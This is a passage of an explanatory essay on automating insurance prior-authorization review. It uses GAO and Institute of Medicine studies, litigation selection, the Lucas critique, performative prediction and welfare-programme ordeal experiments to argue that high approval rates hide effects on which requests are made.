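# When AI automates a review that approves nearly everything: effects on who asks and what they ask for

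## What does a review step do besides approve or refuse?

A review step requires a requester (a person, firm or AI agent) to get approval before acting or collecting payment. Examples include a planning office approving a builder's drawings before work starts and a manager signing expense claims. Many review steps approve almost everything, and software can now check requests against written rules, so these steps seem like obvious candidates for automation. The effects of automating them depend partly on what they do besides approve or refuse requests. American health insurance, where such checks became common in the 1980s, is a useful example.

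Utilization review is an insurer's check on whether care is necessary. It can come before, during or after treatment, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an overview by the health policy research group KFF. The Institute of Medicine's *Utilization Management* (1989) gives the example of a review firm that telephones a hospital every third day to find out whether a heart-attack patient still needs to be there. Prior authorization is utilization review in which the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. UnitedHealthcare, for instance, requires it for outpatient CT, MRI and PET scans.

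### One request for a scan

The standard example in *Medicare Part B Imaging Services*, a 2008 study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, is a patient with lower back pain and no other symptoms. The doctor is considering an MRI of the lower spine.

The doctor first has to decide whether to request approval. If the doctor scans without asking, UnitedHealthcare may refuse the claim, and it does not let the provider bill the patient instead. Preparing a request takes work. *Easing Prior Authorization for Advanced Imaging* (Parad and Gallo, 2024) recommends including signed visit notes, examination findings, test results, and treatments that have already failed. Parad and Gallo are physicians at Evolent, which reviews requests for insurers. They write that for most joint scans, the patient should have made a good-faith effort at physical therapy or something similar for at least four to six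 weeks within the past six months. The doctor can skip this for certain findings, such as a neurological deficit in a spine patient, but only if the finding is in the notes.

Priority Health's *Advanced diagnostic imaging auth approval process*, one insurer's instructions to doctors, describes how a request moves from one reviewer to the next. A referral specialist may approve it or pass it to a nurse, who may approve it or pass it further up. In GAO's example, the nurse works for a radiology benefits manager, a firm that insurers hire to control the use of scans. The nurse asks how long the pain has lasted and whether the doctor has tried conservative treatment. If the patient has a history of cancer, an unexplained fever or pain that has lasted more than six weeks, the nurse waives the conservative treatment and approves the scan. Otherwise, the nurse leans towards refusal. The doctor can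 argue the case with one of the firm's radiologists, send more information, accept a different test or drop the request. If the doctor simply insists on the scan, the firm will probably refuse it.

An insurer that approves 190 of the 200 requests it receives in a week has an approval rate of 95 percent, no matter how many other doctors considered asking and decided not to. Officials of the insurers and review firms told GAO that they refused few requests outright because doctors who saw the evidence against a scan usually agreed to a more suitable test or dropped the idea. GAO's diagram of the process counts a request that the doctor has changed to another test as approved. These officials had an interest in giving this account. GAO had also picked 17 health plans known for managing scans actively, and the federal health department objected that the only data on the review firms' success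 were self-reported.

The Institute of Medicine describes a similar case in hospital care, in which a surgeon planned to admit a patient two days before a gallbladder operation. The reviewer accepted the operation and the hospital stay but questioned the two days beforehand. The surgeon agreed to admit her on the day of the operation, which saved the insurer two days of hospital care.

### Four effects, one of them on record

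A request is sound if it would meet the review's own standard were all the facts known, and unsound otherwise. The most obvious thing a review step does is refuse unsound requests. Those refusals go into a log, where anyone can count them, along with the reviewers' mistakes. O'Reilly's *How Medicare Advantage plans wrongly deny prior auth requests*, written for the American Medical Association, reports one count of such mistakes. Federal inspectors found that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage plans (private insurers' version of the public scheme for older Americans) had refused met Medicare's own clinical coverage rules.

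A review step also discourages requests because asking takes time, effort and money and causes delay, whatever the decision. An assistant who spends half an hour collecting therapy reports has lost that half hour even if the insurer says yes. The Institute of Medicine's *Impact of Prior Review Programs* (1989) reports that the Mayo Clinic expected to spend at least half a million dollars in 1988 on meeting the demands of review programmes.

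Some of the effort of asking for approval is useful, since a reviewer cannot judge a request for a scan without knowing what the doctor found. Other parts are an ordeal, meaning effort that benefits nobody directly but may affect who applies. An example is retyping a patient's history into an insurer's form when it is already in the attached notes. In *Strategic sorting*, an analysis of ordeals in health care, the economist Zeckhauser (2020) counts elaborate approval forms as ordeals and says they might do some good, because a doctor may not fill in the form when the procedure is worth too little to the patient. He distinguishes ordeals from burdens whose savings outweigh the inconvenience, such as a telephone menu that saves a clinic more in wages than callers would pay to reach a person. But the doctor's office does the paperwork for an approval form and the patient gets the scan, so whether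 the request goes in depends on how busy the office is as well as how much the patient needs the scan.

Review may also deter people, who forgo or alter requests or acts because a reviewer may check and refuse or penalise them. Optum's *How silent denials erode hospital margins* describes hospital case managers who learn an insurer's habits and then leave a patient classed as an outpatient because they believe the insurer would reject an inpatient stay. Optum has a commercial reason to call this dangerous, since it supplies the physician advisers who would otherwise receive such cases, but the behaviour is plausible. In health care, the change in what doctors propose when they know someone will review it is called the sentinel effect.

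Deterrence, where the prospect of a check puts people off asking, is easy to confuse with the effort of asking, because both stop requests from being made. Extreme cases show the difference. If a form takes forty minutes and the insurer approves every one, only the effort can put a doctor off. Deterrence is the only one of the two that can stop a doctor from making a request that takes one click but that a radiologist will read closely.

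Finally, requesters prepare better. Parad and Gallo advise doctors to try an ultrasound and laboratory tests before a CT scan of the abdomen, to think twice before ordering scans of the abdomen and pelvis together, and to order only tests that could change the treatment. They also advise attaching the right documents. An ultrasound done first may settle the question and spare the patient the radiation, while attaching a missing report changes the insurer's answer but not the patient's care. The officials GAO interviewed said that doctors who had been through the questions about one patient also ordered more sensibly for the next one with the same condition.

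Hidden selection is a review step's effect on which requests people make and in what form, as distinct from which ones the reviewer refuses. For example, a doctor who argued with the reviewing nurse about a back scan in March might send a similar patient to physical therapy in April without requesting anything. The log shows the refusals but not this effect. In a 1989 list of ways to measure review programmes, the Institute of Medicine wrote that counts of requests and refusals "cannot tap" the sentinel effect, because they leave out admissions for which no doctor sought approval. It added that such counts can overstate what refusals achieve, since a hospital that expects the reviewer to cut its request can ask for more days than it wants.

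People close to the system disagree about which of these effects reduces the number of scans. The insurers' trade association told GAO that prior authorization mainly taught doctors to follow practice standards. A coalition of imaging providers, manufacturers and patient groups replied that it saved money by burdening doctors and taught them little or nothing. GAO's interviews can't show who is right, because either effect would lead to fewer scans. The difference matters for automation because a machine could remove the burden and still teach doctors the standards, or keep the burden and stop teaching them.

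### Three things that "automation" can mean

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), makes a serious case for automating these approvals. It argues that prior authorization suits automation because insurers approve most requests. Patients would wait less, and medical reviewers would have more time for difficult cases. The brief cites a 2024 survey of large health insurers, 37 percent of which reported using AI for prior authorization. It proposes automating only clearly allowable requests and leaving complex ones to medical professionals. This reasoning holds for the requests doctors submit now, and it holds for future requests if doctors keep submitting the same ones, prepared with the same care, after approval is automated.

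The effect of automating a review depends on which change the insurer or the doctor makes, because "automating" can mean at least three things. The insurer may have an AI decide in place of a person, or it may approve every request automatically, which doesn't require AI. Or the doctor may use an AI to prepare the request while the review stays the same.

| Change | Refusing unsound requests | Cost of asking | Prospect of a check | Preparation |
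|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI decides | Depends on the AI's accuracy | Same if the form stays; lower if the AI reads the records itself | Depends on what requesters believe about the AI | May shift towards whatever requesters think the AI rewards |
| Everything is approved | Ends | Ends only if the form goes too | Ends once requesters notice | Likely to fade, unless advice continues |
| An AI prepares the request | Same rules, but reviewers see more complete files | Falls | Same, unless extra requests leave less time for each | Paperwork improves; the medical work-up may not |

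When an AI is said to "decide" requests, it usually makes only some of the decisions. Several American states, including Illinois according to KFF, allow only a licensed professional to refuse care on medical grounds. Under such a law, an AI can approve requests by itself but has to send every likely refusal to a person. An insurer could then leave its refusals unchanged and still change what doctors ask for, if the form became shorter or doctors came to think that nobody read the easy cases. AI can also be introduced along with a new check, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, which is testing AI in prior authorization for selected services in six states.

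A review step can keep much of its effect even if it approves everything. Three of the 17 plans in GAO's study used what they called prior notification. The doctor had to contact the plan before sending a patient for a scan, and the plan could suggest a better test, but the choice remained the doctor's. Such a plan can no longer refuse a scan, but asking still takes effort, and the plan can still teach the doctor. An insurer that also drops the required contact loses both of these effects. *What if They Threw a Revolution And No Health Plans Showed Up?* (Heimoff, 1999) reported that United HealthCare, which had been approving 99 percent of requests, announced in late 1999 that it was making advance authorization "obsolete".

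AI can prepare a request without any decision by the insurer. Mello and colleagues describe tools that pull facts from the patient's record, explain why the treatment is necessary and check the file for gaps. This should help sound requests, because missing documents are a common reason for refusal. The same tools can write an equally tidy case for a scan the patient doesn't need, and they make it less work to try. Some of the effort remains, because a patient still has to complete six weeks of physical therapy, for example, before software can find the discharge summary.

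### Who stays away

It is unclear whether this hidden selection is worth keeping, because a review step can deter unsound requests, sound ones or both, and nothing in its design ensures that it deters mainly the unsound ones. GAO calls lower back pain a common condition for which doctors order MRI scans inappropriately, so making those scans harder to request could well save money and prevent pointless tests. But the American College of Radiology, whose members read scans for a living, complains that prior authorization most often delays clinically important studies. Its examples include follow-up scans for cancer patients and MRIs for muscle and joint injuries. The same form could have both effects in the same clinic.

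For some treatments, the friction of review looks harmful on balance. In *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions*, a study of a medicine for opioid addiction among Medicare patients, removing prior authorization was associated with about 24 percent fewer hospital admissions and 36 percent fewer emergency visits. Yearly drug spending rose by about $49 per plan, and other health spending fell by about $479. These are all statistical associations with wide margins of error. The estimate for emergency visits ranges from almost no change to about 26 fewer per plan per year.

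There is little older evidence for or against harm to patients. In 1989, the Institute of Medicine found no documented cases of prior review damaging the quality of care, but said it would be tenuous to infer that there were none. In a survey it cited, almost a third of the doctors believed that a delayed or refused authorization had made their patients worse, but only 30 percent of those approached had replied, and doctors with grievances were probably the most likely to reply. The Institute also reported a concern that some doctors give in to reviewers they think are wrong, to avoid the hassle. An insurer's records would show these doctors as having agreed to a better test.

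Removing friction can be a loss or a gain. It lets in unsound requests that the effort of asking or the check itself had deterred, and these can waste money and cause harm. But it also allows sound requests that should have been made before, and saves every requester time. The balance will differ between a back scan and an addiction medicine, even if the approval rate is 95 percent for both.

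## Why can't a high approval rate show that a review is useless?

The approval rate counts only the requests that people decided to make, and the review itself influences that decision. A simple rule shows how. Suppose approval is worth v to a requester who thinks the chance of getting it is p. Asking costs c in time, effort and delay, whatever the answer. A refusal costs a further F, which might be an awkward conversation with a patient or a poor record with the insurer. It pays to ask if

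p·v ≥ c + (1 − p)·F

The left side is the expected gain. The right side is the cost of asking plus the expected cost of being refused. The lowest value of approval at which it pays to ask is therefore

(c + (1 − p)·F) / p

Suppose that asking costs $10, a refusal costs $20, and the reviewer approves 99 percent of sound requests and 40 percent of unsound ones. The table shows the minimum a request must be worth to justify asking, first under these assumptions, then if asking is free, and then if approval is automatic.

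| | Sound request | Unsound request |
|---|---|---|
| Asking costs $10, refusal costs $20 | about $10 | $55 |
| Asking is free, refusal costs $20 | about $0.20 | $30 |
| Asking costs $10, everything is approved | $10 | $10 |

The form takes $10 of work for everyone. A doctor whose requests have a 40 percent chance of approval has to fill in two and a half forms, on average, for each approval. That is $25 of work, and the one and a half refusals cost another $30. A doctor with sound requests needs barely more than one form per approval. The form therefore deters unsound requests more than sound ones, as long as the reviewer refuses many of the unsound ones. If the insurer approves everything, everyone needs just one form per approval. The form then deters only people to whom approval is worth less than $10, whether or not the treatment is justified.

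Economists who study grants and journals make a similar argument. In Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* (2024), applying takes effort, so stronger candidates choose to apply because they are more likely to win a grant. In the model in Baghestanian and Popov's *On Publication, Refereeing, and Working Hard* (2015), less precise refereeing attracts more papers from less able authors because it improves their chances.

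The rule rests on the strong assumption that requesters have a rough idea of whether their request is sound. If a doctor can't tell, p is the same for both kinds of request and the form doesn't separate them. The rule also assumes that v, the value to the requester, reflects the patient's need, but the two may have little to do with each other. A clinic that earned $400 from each scan would fill in the form whether or not the patient needed the scan.

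Strong applicants may also have less to gain. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI in recruitment, cites a randomised trial with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring an interview evaluated by an AI reduced the share who continued by about 53 percent, and the most qualified applicants were especially likely to drop out, perhaps because they had other options. More generally, evidence is mixed on who gives up when applying takes effort, so the rule's prediction that effort mainly deters unsound requests won't always hold.

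### Two worlds with the same log

A hypothetical insurer received 810 requests last year, 780 sound and 30 unsound. Its reviewers refused 8 of the sound requests and 18 of the unsound ones. They approved the other 784, or 96.8 percent.

In world A, doctors decided against making another 190 requests, of which 20 were sound and 170 unsound. In world B, there were no such requests. The insurer's log is the same in both worlds. The table shows what happens if the insurer drops the form and approves everything, and what happens in world A if an AI takes over the review.

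| | Requests | Approval rate | Sound requests approved | Unsound requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review, either world | 810 | 96.8% | 772 | 12 |
| Everything approved, world B | 810 | 100% | 780 | 30 |
| Everything approved, world A | 1,000 | 100% | 800 | 200 |
| Equally accurate AI, free asking, world A | 1,000 | about 87% | about 792 | 80 |

Approving everything adds 18 unsound approvals in world B and 188 in world A. It also adds 8 sound approvals in world B and 28 in world A, which benefit the patients who receive them.

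Keeping the form while approving everything could be the worst choice in world A. Suppose approval is worth between $30 and $55 to the doctors behind the 170 missing unsound requests, and between 20 cents and $10 to those behind the 20 missing sound ones. Under the rule, all these doctors stay away from the old review. Once approval is certain, the $10 form still deters all 20 sound requests but none of the 170 unsound ones.

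In the last row, which is closer to what insurers propose, the AI is exactly as accurate as the human reviewers. It refuses 60 percent of unsound requests and about 1 percent of sound ones. But it reads the medical records itself, so asking takes no effort and all 1,000 requests come in. The number of unsound requests approved rises from 12 to 80. If the insurer had tested the AI on last year's 810 requests, it would have found the AI as accurate as its staff. Managers might think the AI was stricter, since the approval rate falls from 97 to 87 percent, but it applies the same standard to a set of requests in which a larger share are unsound.

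Greater accuracy could offset this. To keep unsound approvals at 12, the AI could approve only 6 percent of the 200 unsound requests. If a refusal still cost $20, those odds would deter any doctor who valued approval at less than about $300. But if refusals cost nothing either, asking is always worthwhile, however accurate the reviewer is.

Azar (2005), in *The Review Process in Economics*, predicts a similar result for academic journals. Submission fees are low, so the main deterrent to submitting a paper is the wait for an answer. Azar argues that faster decisions would attract many more low-quality papers to good journals, giving referees more work and raising the rejection rate. An insurer that cuts a two-week wait to two seconds makes a similar change, although in medicine the wait also harms patients.

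### Lawsuits that never reach a judge

Legal scholars have the same problem when they try to learn about the law from trials. Priest and Klein (1984) argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that the disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the reasoning in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Every dispute can be placed on a line according to how careless the defendant was, with the legal standard at one point on the line. Each side estimates where its dispute lies, with some error. They go to trial if the plaintiff is so much more optimistic about the plaintiff's chances than the defendant is that no settlement would suit both.

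This mostly happens in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the legal standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation (a typical error) below it. The plaintiff then puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50 percent, and the defendant puts it at 16 percent. If both estimates are much further below the standard but still one standard deviation apart, the two sides put the chance at about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they have little reason to pay for a trial. Priest and Klein predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whether the law was strict or lenient.

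The prediction of 50 percent has less support than the basic point about selection. Klerman and Lee report that most models of litigation don't support the prediction, while a large body of evidence shows that tried cases differ from settled ones. In a study by Studdert and Mello, experts read the files of malpractice claims. Ten percent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that did not.

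Eisenberg and Farber (1996), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, look at an earlier decision, whether to sue, which is more like a doctor's decision to request approval. They note that fewer than one in ten victims of malpractice or faulty products take legal action. Those who do tend to be people for whom suing is a small burden, in stress as well as money, and a small burden makes even a weak case worth filing. They assume that this burden varies more among individuals than among corporations, which have to watch their profits, so lawsuits by individuals should include more weak cases.

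In records of 218,120 federal cases, individuals who sued won 60.8 percent of the time and corporations that sued won 83.6 percent. This fits the theory, but individuals and corporations sue over different things. Plaintiffs won 99 percent of foreclosure cases, for example, and lenders presumably filed most of those. At trial the gap was much smaller, with individuals winning 58.6 percent of the time and corporations 64.8 percent. The records also list no winner for about three quarters of the cases that ended without a trial verdict.

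### When a change of policy changes the data

The economist Robert Lucas made a more general version of this argument about government policy, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists were fitting statistical models to past data and using them to compare untried policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these comparisons were invalid, however well the models fitted the past, because the data came from people making the best decisions they could under the old policy, and a new policy would change those decisions.

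One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller whose price rises can't tell at first whether other prices are rising too, so the seller takes some of the rise as a sign of extra demand and produces more. The data therefore show output rising with inflation. But if the government raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and output returns to its usual path. The old data were accurate, but they came from a time when sellers didn't expect the extra inflation.

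An approval log has the same weakness, because doctors chose the requests in it expecting someone to check them. Lucas also thought that people learn only gradually about unannounced policy changes. An insurer that quietly began approving everything might therefore keep receiving the usual kinds of requests for months, and its managers could wrongly conclude that the review had never mattered. Some models of mortgage default failed for a related reason when lenders changed how they approved loans.

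Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are about. A later survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also titled *Performative Prediction*, writes D(θ) for the data that arise once people have responded to a model θ, and Risk(θ, D) for the model's average error on data D. If φ is the model in use now, the error of a new model θ after the switch is

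Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A test on existing data measures only the first term on the right, so it leaves out the effect of people's response, which is in the bracket. In the example above, the AI makes 20 mistakes on the 810 old requests (2.5 percent) and about 88 on the 1,000 new ones (8.8 percent). The test on old requests misses more than two thirds of the error rate on the new ones.

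Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its own use produces. They compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing in the data counts against the model, even though a different model might do better once people responded to it. Data produced under a review can similarly hide the review's harm as well as its benefits. If a burdensome form drives away patients who need treatment, the insurer's log doesn't record them either.

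The insurer could retrain the AI on the new requests as they arrive. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the error function is well behaved. Under these conditions, the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. But *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that retraining can diverge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be the best one available.

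### Koren's gatekeeper

An insurer might also add an AI stage before its human review. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023) models this kind of change in hiring. Candidates have a rough idea of how well they fit a job and decide whether to apply. A gatekeeper, such as an AI that reads applications, then decides who may take a test. Its signal about each candidate is correct with probability q. Only candidates who get past the gatekeeper have to prepare for the test and travel to it. Those who fit the job well always pass the test, and those who fit badly sometimes pass too.

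Without a gatekeeper, weak candidates stay away because they would probably pay for the test and fail it. A gatekeeper makes applying less risky because it will probably turn them away before they have paid anything. A more accurate gatekeeper therefore leads to a weaker average applicant. In the model, candidates apply if their odds of being a good fit reach a threshold, and a gatekeeper that is right with probability q multiplies that threshold by (1 − q)/q. If it is right three quarters of the time, the threshold falls to a third of what it was. With the costs from Koren's numerical example, and a pool in which half the candidates fit the job, people apply without a gatekeeper if they see at least a 14 percent chance of being a good fit. With this gatekeeper, a 5 percent chance is enough.

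A good enough gatekeeper still improves the final decisions, but a poor one can make them worse. In the same example, Koren's formulas imply that a gatekeeper that is right 60 percent of the time lowers the share of correct decisions from about 77 percent to 70 percent. The share would have fallen to about 71 percent even if the same candidates had applied as before, so nearly all of the loss comes from the gatekeeper's mistakes rather than from the change in who applies. That change would matter more in a process that relied heavily on weak candidates staying away.

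Koren finds that candidates become more selective again if the firm sometimes skips the gatekeeper at random and candidates know this. In a version of the model where two candidates compete for one job, each tends to become more hesitant to apply when the gatekeeper gets better at judging the rival. Koren also applies the idea to journals, where an editor's quick rejection saves authors a long wait but may make them less careful about what they submit.

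*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to screening software that learns from past candidates. In the model, the firm publishes, for each group, the share of people passing the screening who turn out to be qualified. People apply only if that share is at least the cost of the later test divided by the value of the job. Horowitz and colleagues show that the software's accuracy on past candidates can be higher than, lower than or equal to its accuracy on the people who then apply.

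An accurate gatekeeper attracts weak candidates, while an accurate reviewer deters unsound requests, because the requester pays at a different point in each case. Everyone who asks pays the $10 in the submission rule, so more accurate review makes an unsound request less worthwhile. Ottaviani (2019), in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, similarly finds that more accurate evaluation reduces applications for research grants when submitting is costly. In Koren's model, candidates pay only after the gatekeeper lets them through. An AI that screens a one-click request, and asks for the full records only if the request looks promising, would work like Koren's gatekeeper. It would spare doctors a lot of useless paperwork, but it would also make a doubtful request less risky to try.

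### What the log can't settle for either side

A critic could reply that this defends the review by pointing to requests nobody has seen. Anyone could defend a review that deters nobody and catches almost nothing in the same way, since it also has a high approval rate. This is a strong reply, and world B is an example of what the critic has in mind. Doctors there spend $8,100 worth of effort on 810 forms to stop 18 unsound requests, or $450 each, and 8 sound requests are also lost. In world A, the same effort stops 188 unsound requests at about $43 each, although 28 sound ones are lost.

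If each unsound scan wasted $200, the review in world B would cost more than it saved, even before the insurer paid the reviewers. The review in world A could well be worth keeping, depending on how much the 28 lost scans mattered to the patients. The approval rate is 96.8 percent in both worlds, so it can't show whether a review is worth keeping.

Other facts can make one world more plausible than the other. Klerman and Lee conclude that Priest and Klein were largely wrong to claim that researchers can learn nothing about the legal standard from trial win rates. With reasonable assumptions about the disputes and the parties, researchers can learn something from the cases that reach trial. The same is true of reviews. If a request takes ten seconds and a refusal has no consequences, the submission rule implies that hardly anyone stays away, so the critic is probably right. If the form takes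 forty minutes and doctors can easily predict which requests the reviewer will refuse, many unsound requests may well be missing from the log.

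## Whom does the trouble of applying keep out?

An insurer's log doesn't record who gave up on the form, but researchers who study welfare programmes can often find out. They can survey whole villages before anyone applies, or look up people who receive one public benefit but have never signed up for another. Many of these studies measure targeting, which is how well a programme's recipients match the people it is meant for.

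The economic case for making applicants go to some trouble comes from *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982). A government that wants to help people in need sees only rough signs of need, such as reported income, which other people can imitate. Suppose a payment would give one applicant 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. If qualifying takes a tedious procedure that reduces each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units, the second has no reason to apply, while the first still gains 89. The first applicant's loss of 11 units benefits nobody, so the procedure is worthwhile only if the government can do more good than that with the money it saves by not paying the second.

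A restriction can even benefit the person it restricts. In another of their examples, A can earn 2 an hour and B only 1. The government taxes A to support B, but it sees only total earnings, so A could work less and collect B's payment. If B may earn freely, the largest payment that doesn't tempt A to do this is 1.25. If the government instead pays only people who earn 3.6 or less, which is below what B would choose to earn, posing as B becomes less attractive to A, and the payment can rise to 1.575. B's wellbeing rises from 3.454 to 3.500 and A's falls from 3.783 to 3.748. The total rises by 0.011, about a tenth of the gain from the unrestricted payment.

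The argument has a condition. Restrictions must "impose substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients", as Nichols and Zeckhauser put it. For an ordeal, what matters is the burden relative to the benefit. Some level of trouble will separate the two groups correctly if

burden ÷ benefit for intended recipients < burden ÷ benefit for everyone else

The table shows their example, where this holds, and an invented one where it doesn't.

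| | Benefit | Burden | Burden ÷ benefit | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form equally hard: person in need | 100 | 11 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Form equally hard: better-off person | 10 | 11 | 1.1 | No |
| Form harder for the poor: person in need | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | No |
| Form harder for the poor: better-off person | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the second case, the person in need might read poorly and have nobody to ask. Changing the length of the form doesn't help. If the government halves it, both people apply, and if the government lengthens it, the person in need is still the first to give up.

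Economists have often assumed that requiring applicants to spend time deters the rich more than the poor, because an hour is worth more in wages to a rich person. Deshpande and Li (2019), in an appendix to *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that the same model gives the opposite result if the burden is mental effort and people with lower earning power find it harder. Even time can weigh more on the poor. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in an early version of *Self-Targeting*, point out that the same loss of money hurts a poor family more, and that richer people may have easier ways of getting to an office.

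Nichols and Zeckhauser knew that their condition could fail for individuals. Medicaid, the American health scheme for people on low incomes, would pay for a girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and care there cost less. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser agreed with the exception but thought the rule might make sense on average, because most people that ill would rather be in hospital. They also accepted that any workable restriction would deny benefits to some people who should have them.

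### Half a day's work and a monthly voucher

In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with the Indonesian government, on a programme that paid poor families about $130 a year for six years. Eligibility depended on a formula that combined about 30 facts an official can easily check, such as the size of the house and whether the family owns a motorbike. The researchers randomly split 400 villages in half. In one half, officials listed families who seemed likely to qualify, interviewed them at home and enrolled those who passed. In the other, families had to travel up to a few kilometres to a registration site, queue, and take the same test. Families lost at most about half a day's work to the trip.

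Beneficiaries were poorer in the villages where people had to apply, consuming 21 percent less per person than beneficiaries in the villages where officials visited homes. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive the money. Officials in the home-visit villages had missed some families they should have interviewed, but this explains only part of the difference. The researchers used their own survey data to work out who would have qualified if officials had interviewed everyone, and those families were still better off, on average, than the ones who applied and passed. People who made the trip were poorer than others with the same possessions, so the decision to apply indicated poverty that the formula missed.

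The application still kept out many of the people the programme was for, since only about 60 percent of the very poor applied. Applications did better in the comparison because the home visits missed even more of the very poor.

The researchers also varied the distance to the registration site at random. A longer trip reduced applications by about as much among the poor as among the rich, so it didn't improve targeting. In the model they fitted to the data, richer families stayed at home mainly because they expected to fail the test. The test was imprecise, and even the poorest families rarely had more than a 40 percent chance of passing. Some families with more than twice the target income had a 5 to 10 percent chance, so they would have needed far more trips for each success. If everyone who queued had received the money, giving up half a day for $780 over six years would have been worthwhile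 for rich and poor alike.

In Kenya, a burden on recipients helped target a health subsidy even though nobody assessed them. Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), in *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism*, studied chlorine solution for treating drinking water. Giving it away protects young children from diarrhoea, but many households take it and never use it. The researchers recruited 1,118 parents of babies in the waiting rooms of four rural clinics, according to *Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL. One group received a large bottle of chlorine and later a second one at home. Another received 12 vouchers, each exchangeable for a small bottle at a local shop or the clinic in a particular month. A third could buy chlorine at half price, about 15 US cents a bottle.

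Three to five months later, the researchers visited the parents and tested their water. They found chlorine in 33.9 percent of homes that had received it directly and 32.9 percent of homes with vouchers, a difference that could easily be chance. But parents redeemed only 40 percent of the vouchers. Hoffmann reports in IFPRI's *Free vouchers provide an efficient means to target disease prevention technology* that the vouchers screened out 88 percent of the households that would have taken free chlorine without using it. Out of every 100 households, about 66 would have taken free chlorine and not used it. The vouchers screened out about 58 of those, along with roughly one household that would have used it. When parents were charged half price, only 12.4 percent of homes had chlorine in their water. Poorer households were more likely to redeem vouchers, while richer ones were more likely to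 buy chlorine.

The walk to the shop worked so well because chlorine is worth almost nothing to a household that won't use it, and the household knows this better than any official. *Expanding Access to Clean Water for the Rural Poor* (Dupas, Nhlema and colleagues), a later trial in Malawi, supports this explanation. It found that monthly coupons picked out likely users better than health workers who brought chlorine on their rounds. The non-users were mostly people who had a protected water source or thought chlorine made water taste bad. Medical requests are often different, because a clinic can earn as much from an unsound request as from a sound one.

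### Closed offices and unopened letters

The American evidence is less favourable to burdens. Social Security Administration field offices help people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li compared areas before and after the agency closed nearby offices. The closures reduced applications in the surrounding areas by 10 percent and the number of people receiving benefits by 16 percent, and the effect lasted.

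The larger fall in recipients suggests the people who stopped applying were more likely than average to qualify, as Equitable Growth's *Who loses disability insurance when it's harder to apply?* explains. Suppose 1,000 people applied before a closure and half succeeded. Afterwards, 900 apply and 420 succeed, so there are 100 fewer applicants and 80 fewer people receiving benefits. The approval rate falls from 50 to about 47 percent, and a manager who saw only that figure might think the closure had attracted weaker claims. Some of those 80 may have lost benefits because they applied without help and were turned down for a badly prepared claim.

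The closures had the largest effects on people with little education and people with moderately severe conditions. An earlier version of the study (Deshpande and Li, 2017) also lists people with low earnings. People with the most severe conditions may have been more determined to apply or had more help. The results partly fit what Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict, since people who were less ill dropped out more. But many of those who dropped out were ill enough to qualify, and the burden also fell hardest on people who would have struggled with the forms.

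Help with applying for food stamps had nearly the opposite effect on who applied. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were on Medicaid, and so probably qualified for food stamps, but didn't receive them. Applicants must fill in a form, prove their identity, address, income and expenses, and attend an interview. The researchers sent one group a letter and a reminder saying they probably qualified. A second group received almost the same letter, with the number of a charity whose staff would fill in the form over the phone and help collect the documents. A third group received nothing.

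Within nine months, 6 percent of the group that got neither a letter nor help had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got only a letter and 18 percent of those who were also offered help. The two letters drew about the same share of calls, so the difference between 11 and 18 percent came from the help. Enrollees received an average of $146 a month in the group that got neither, $115 in the letter-only group and $101 in the group offered help. Poorer people receive larger food-stamp payments, so the letters and the help brought in people who were less poor. These people also had fewer chronic illnesses.

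Removing some of the paperwork attracted people with less need, which suggests the ordeal had been screening as intended, but many of them were still eligible. The group offered help and the group left alone were almost the same size. With help, 2,519 people applied and 1,861 enrolled. Without it, 817 applied and 613 enrolled. The approval rate was about 75 percent in both groups. The help therefore brought in about 1,250 more people who met the rules, and the average payments imply that they received roughly $80 a month each.

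These people also seem unlikely to have considered the form and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Applying took about five hours, according to a survey from the late 1990s, and the rules have become easier since. New enrollees received about $1,300 a year. Some people may have felt ashamed to ask, but in other surveys about half of those who probably qualified and didn't apply said they hadn't known they were eligible. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that people underestimate what they would gain, and that the neediest underestimate it most.

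This undermines an important part of the case for ordeals. Someone who only just decides against applying loses almost nothing if they have judged correctly, but can lose a lot if they have underestimated the benefit. Help by phone can't reach people who don't open the letter. In Pennsylvania, about 70 percent of those who received a letter never called, and they looked needier than those who did.

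### When the people kept out are also cheap

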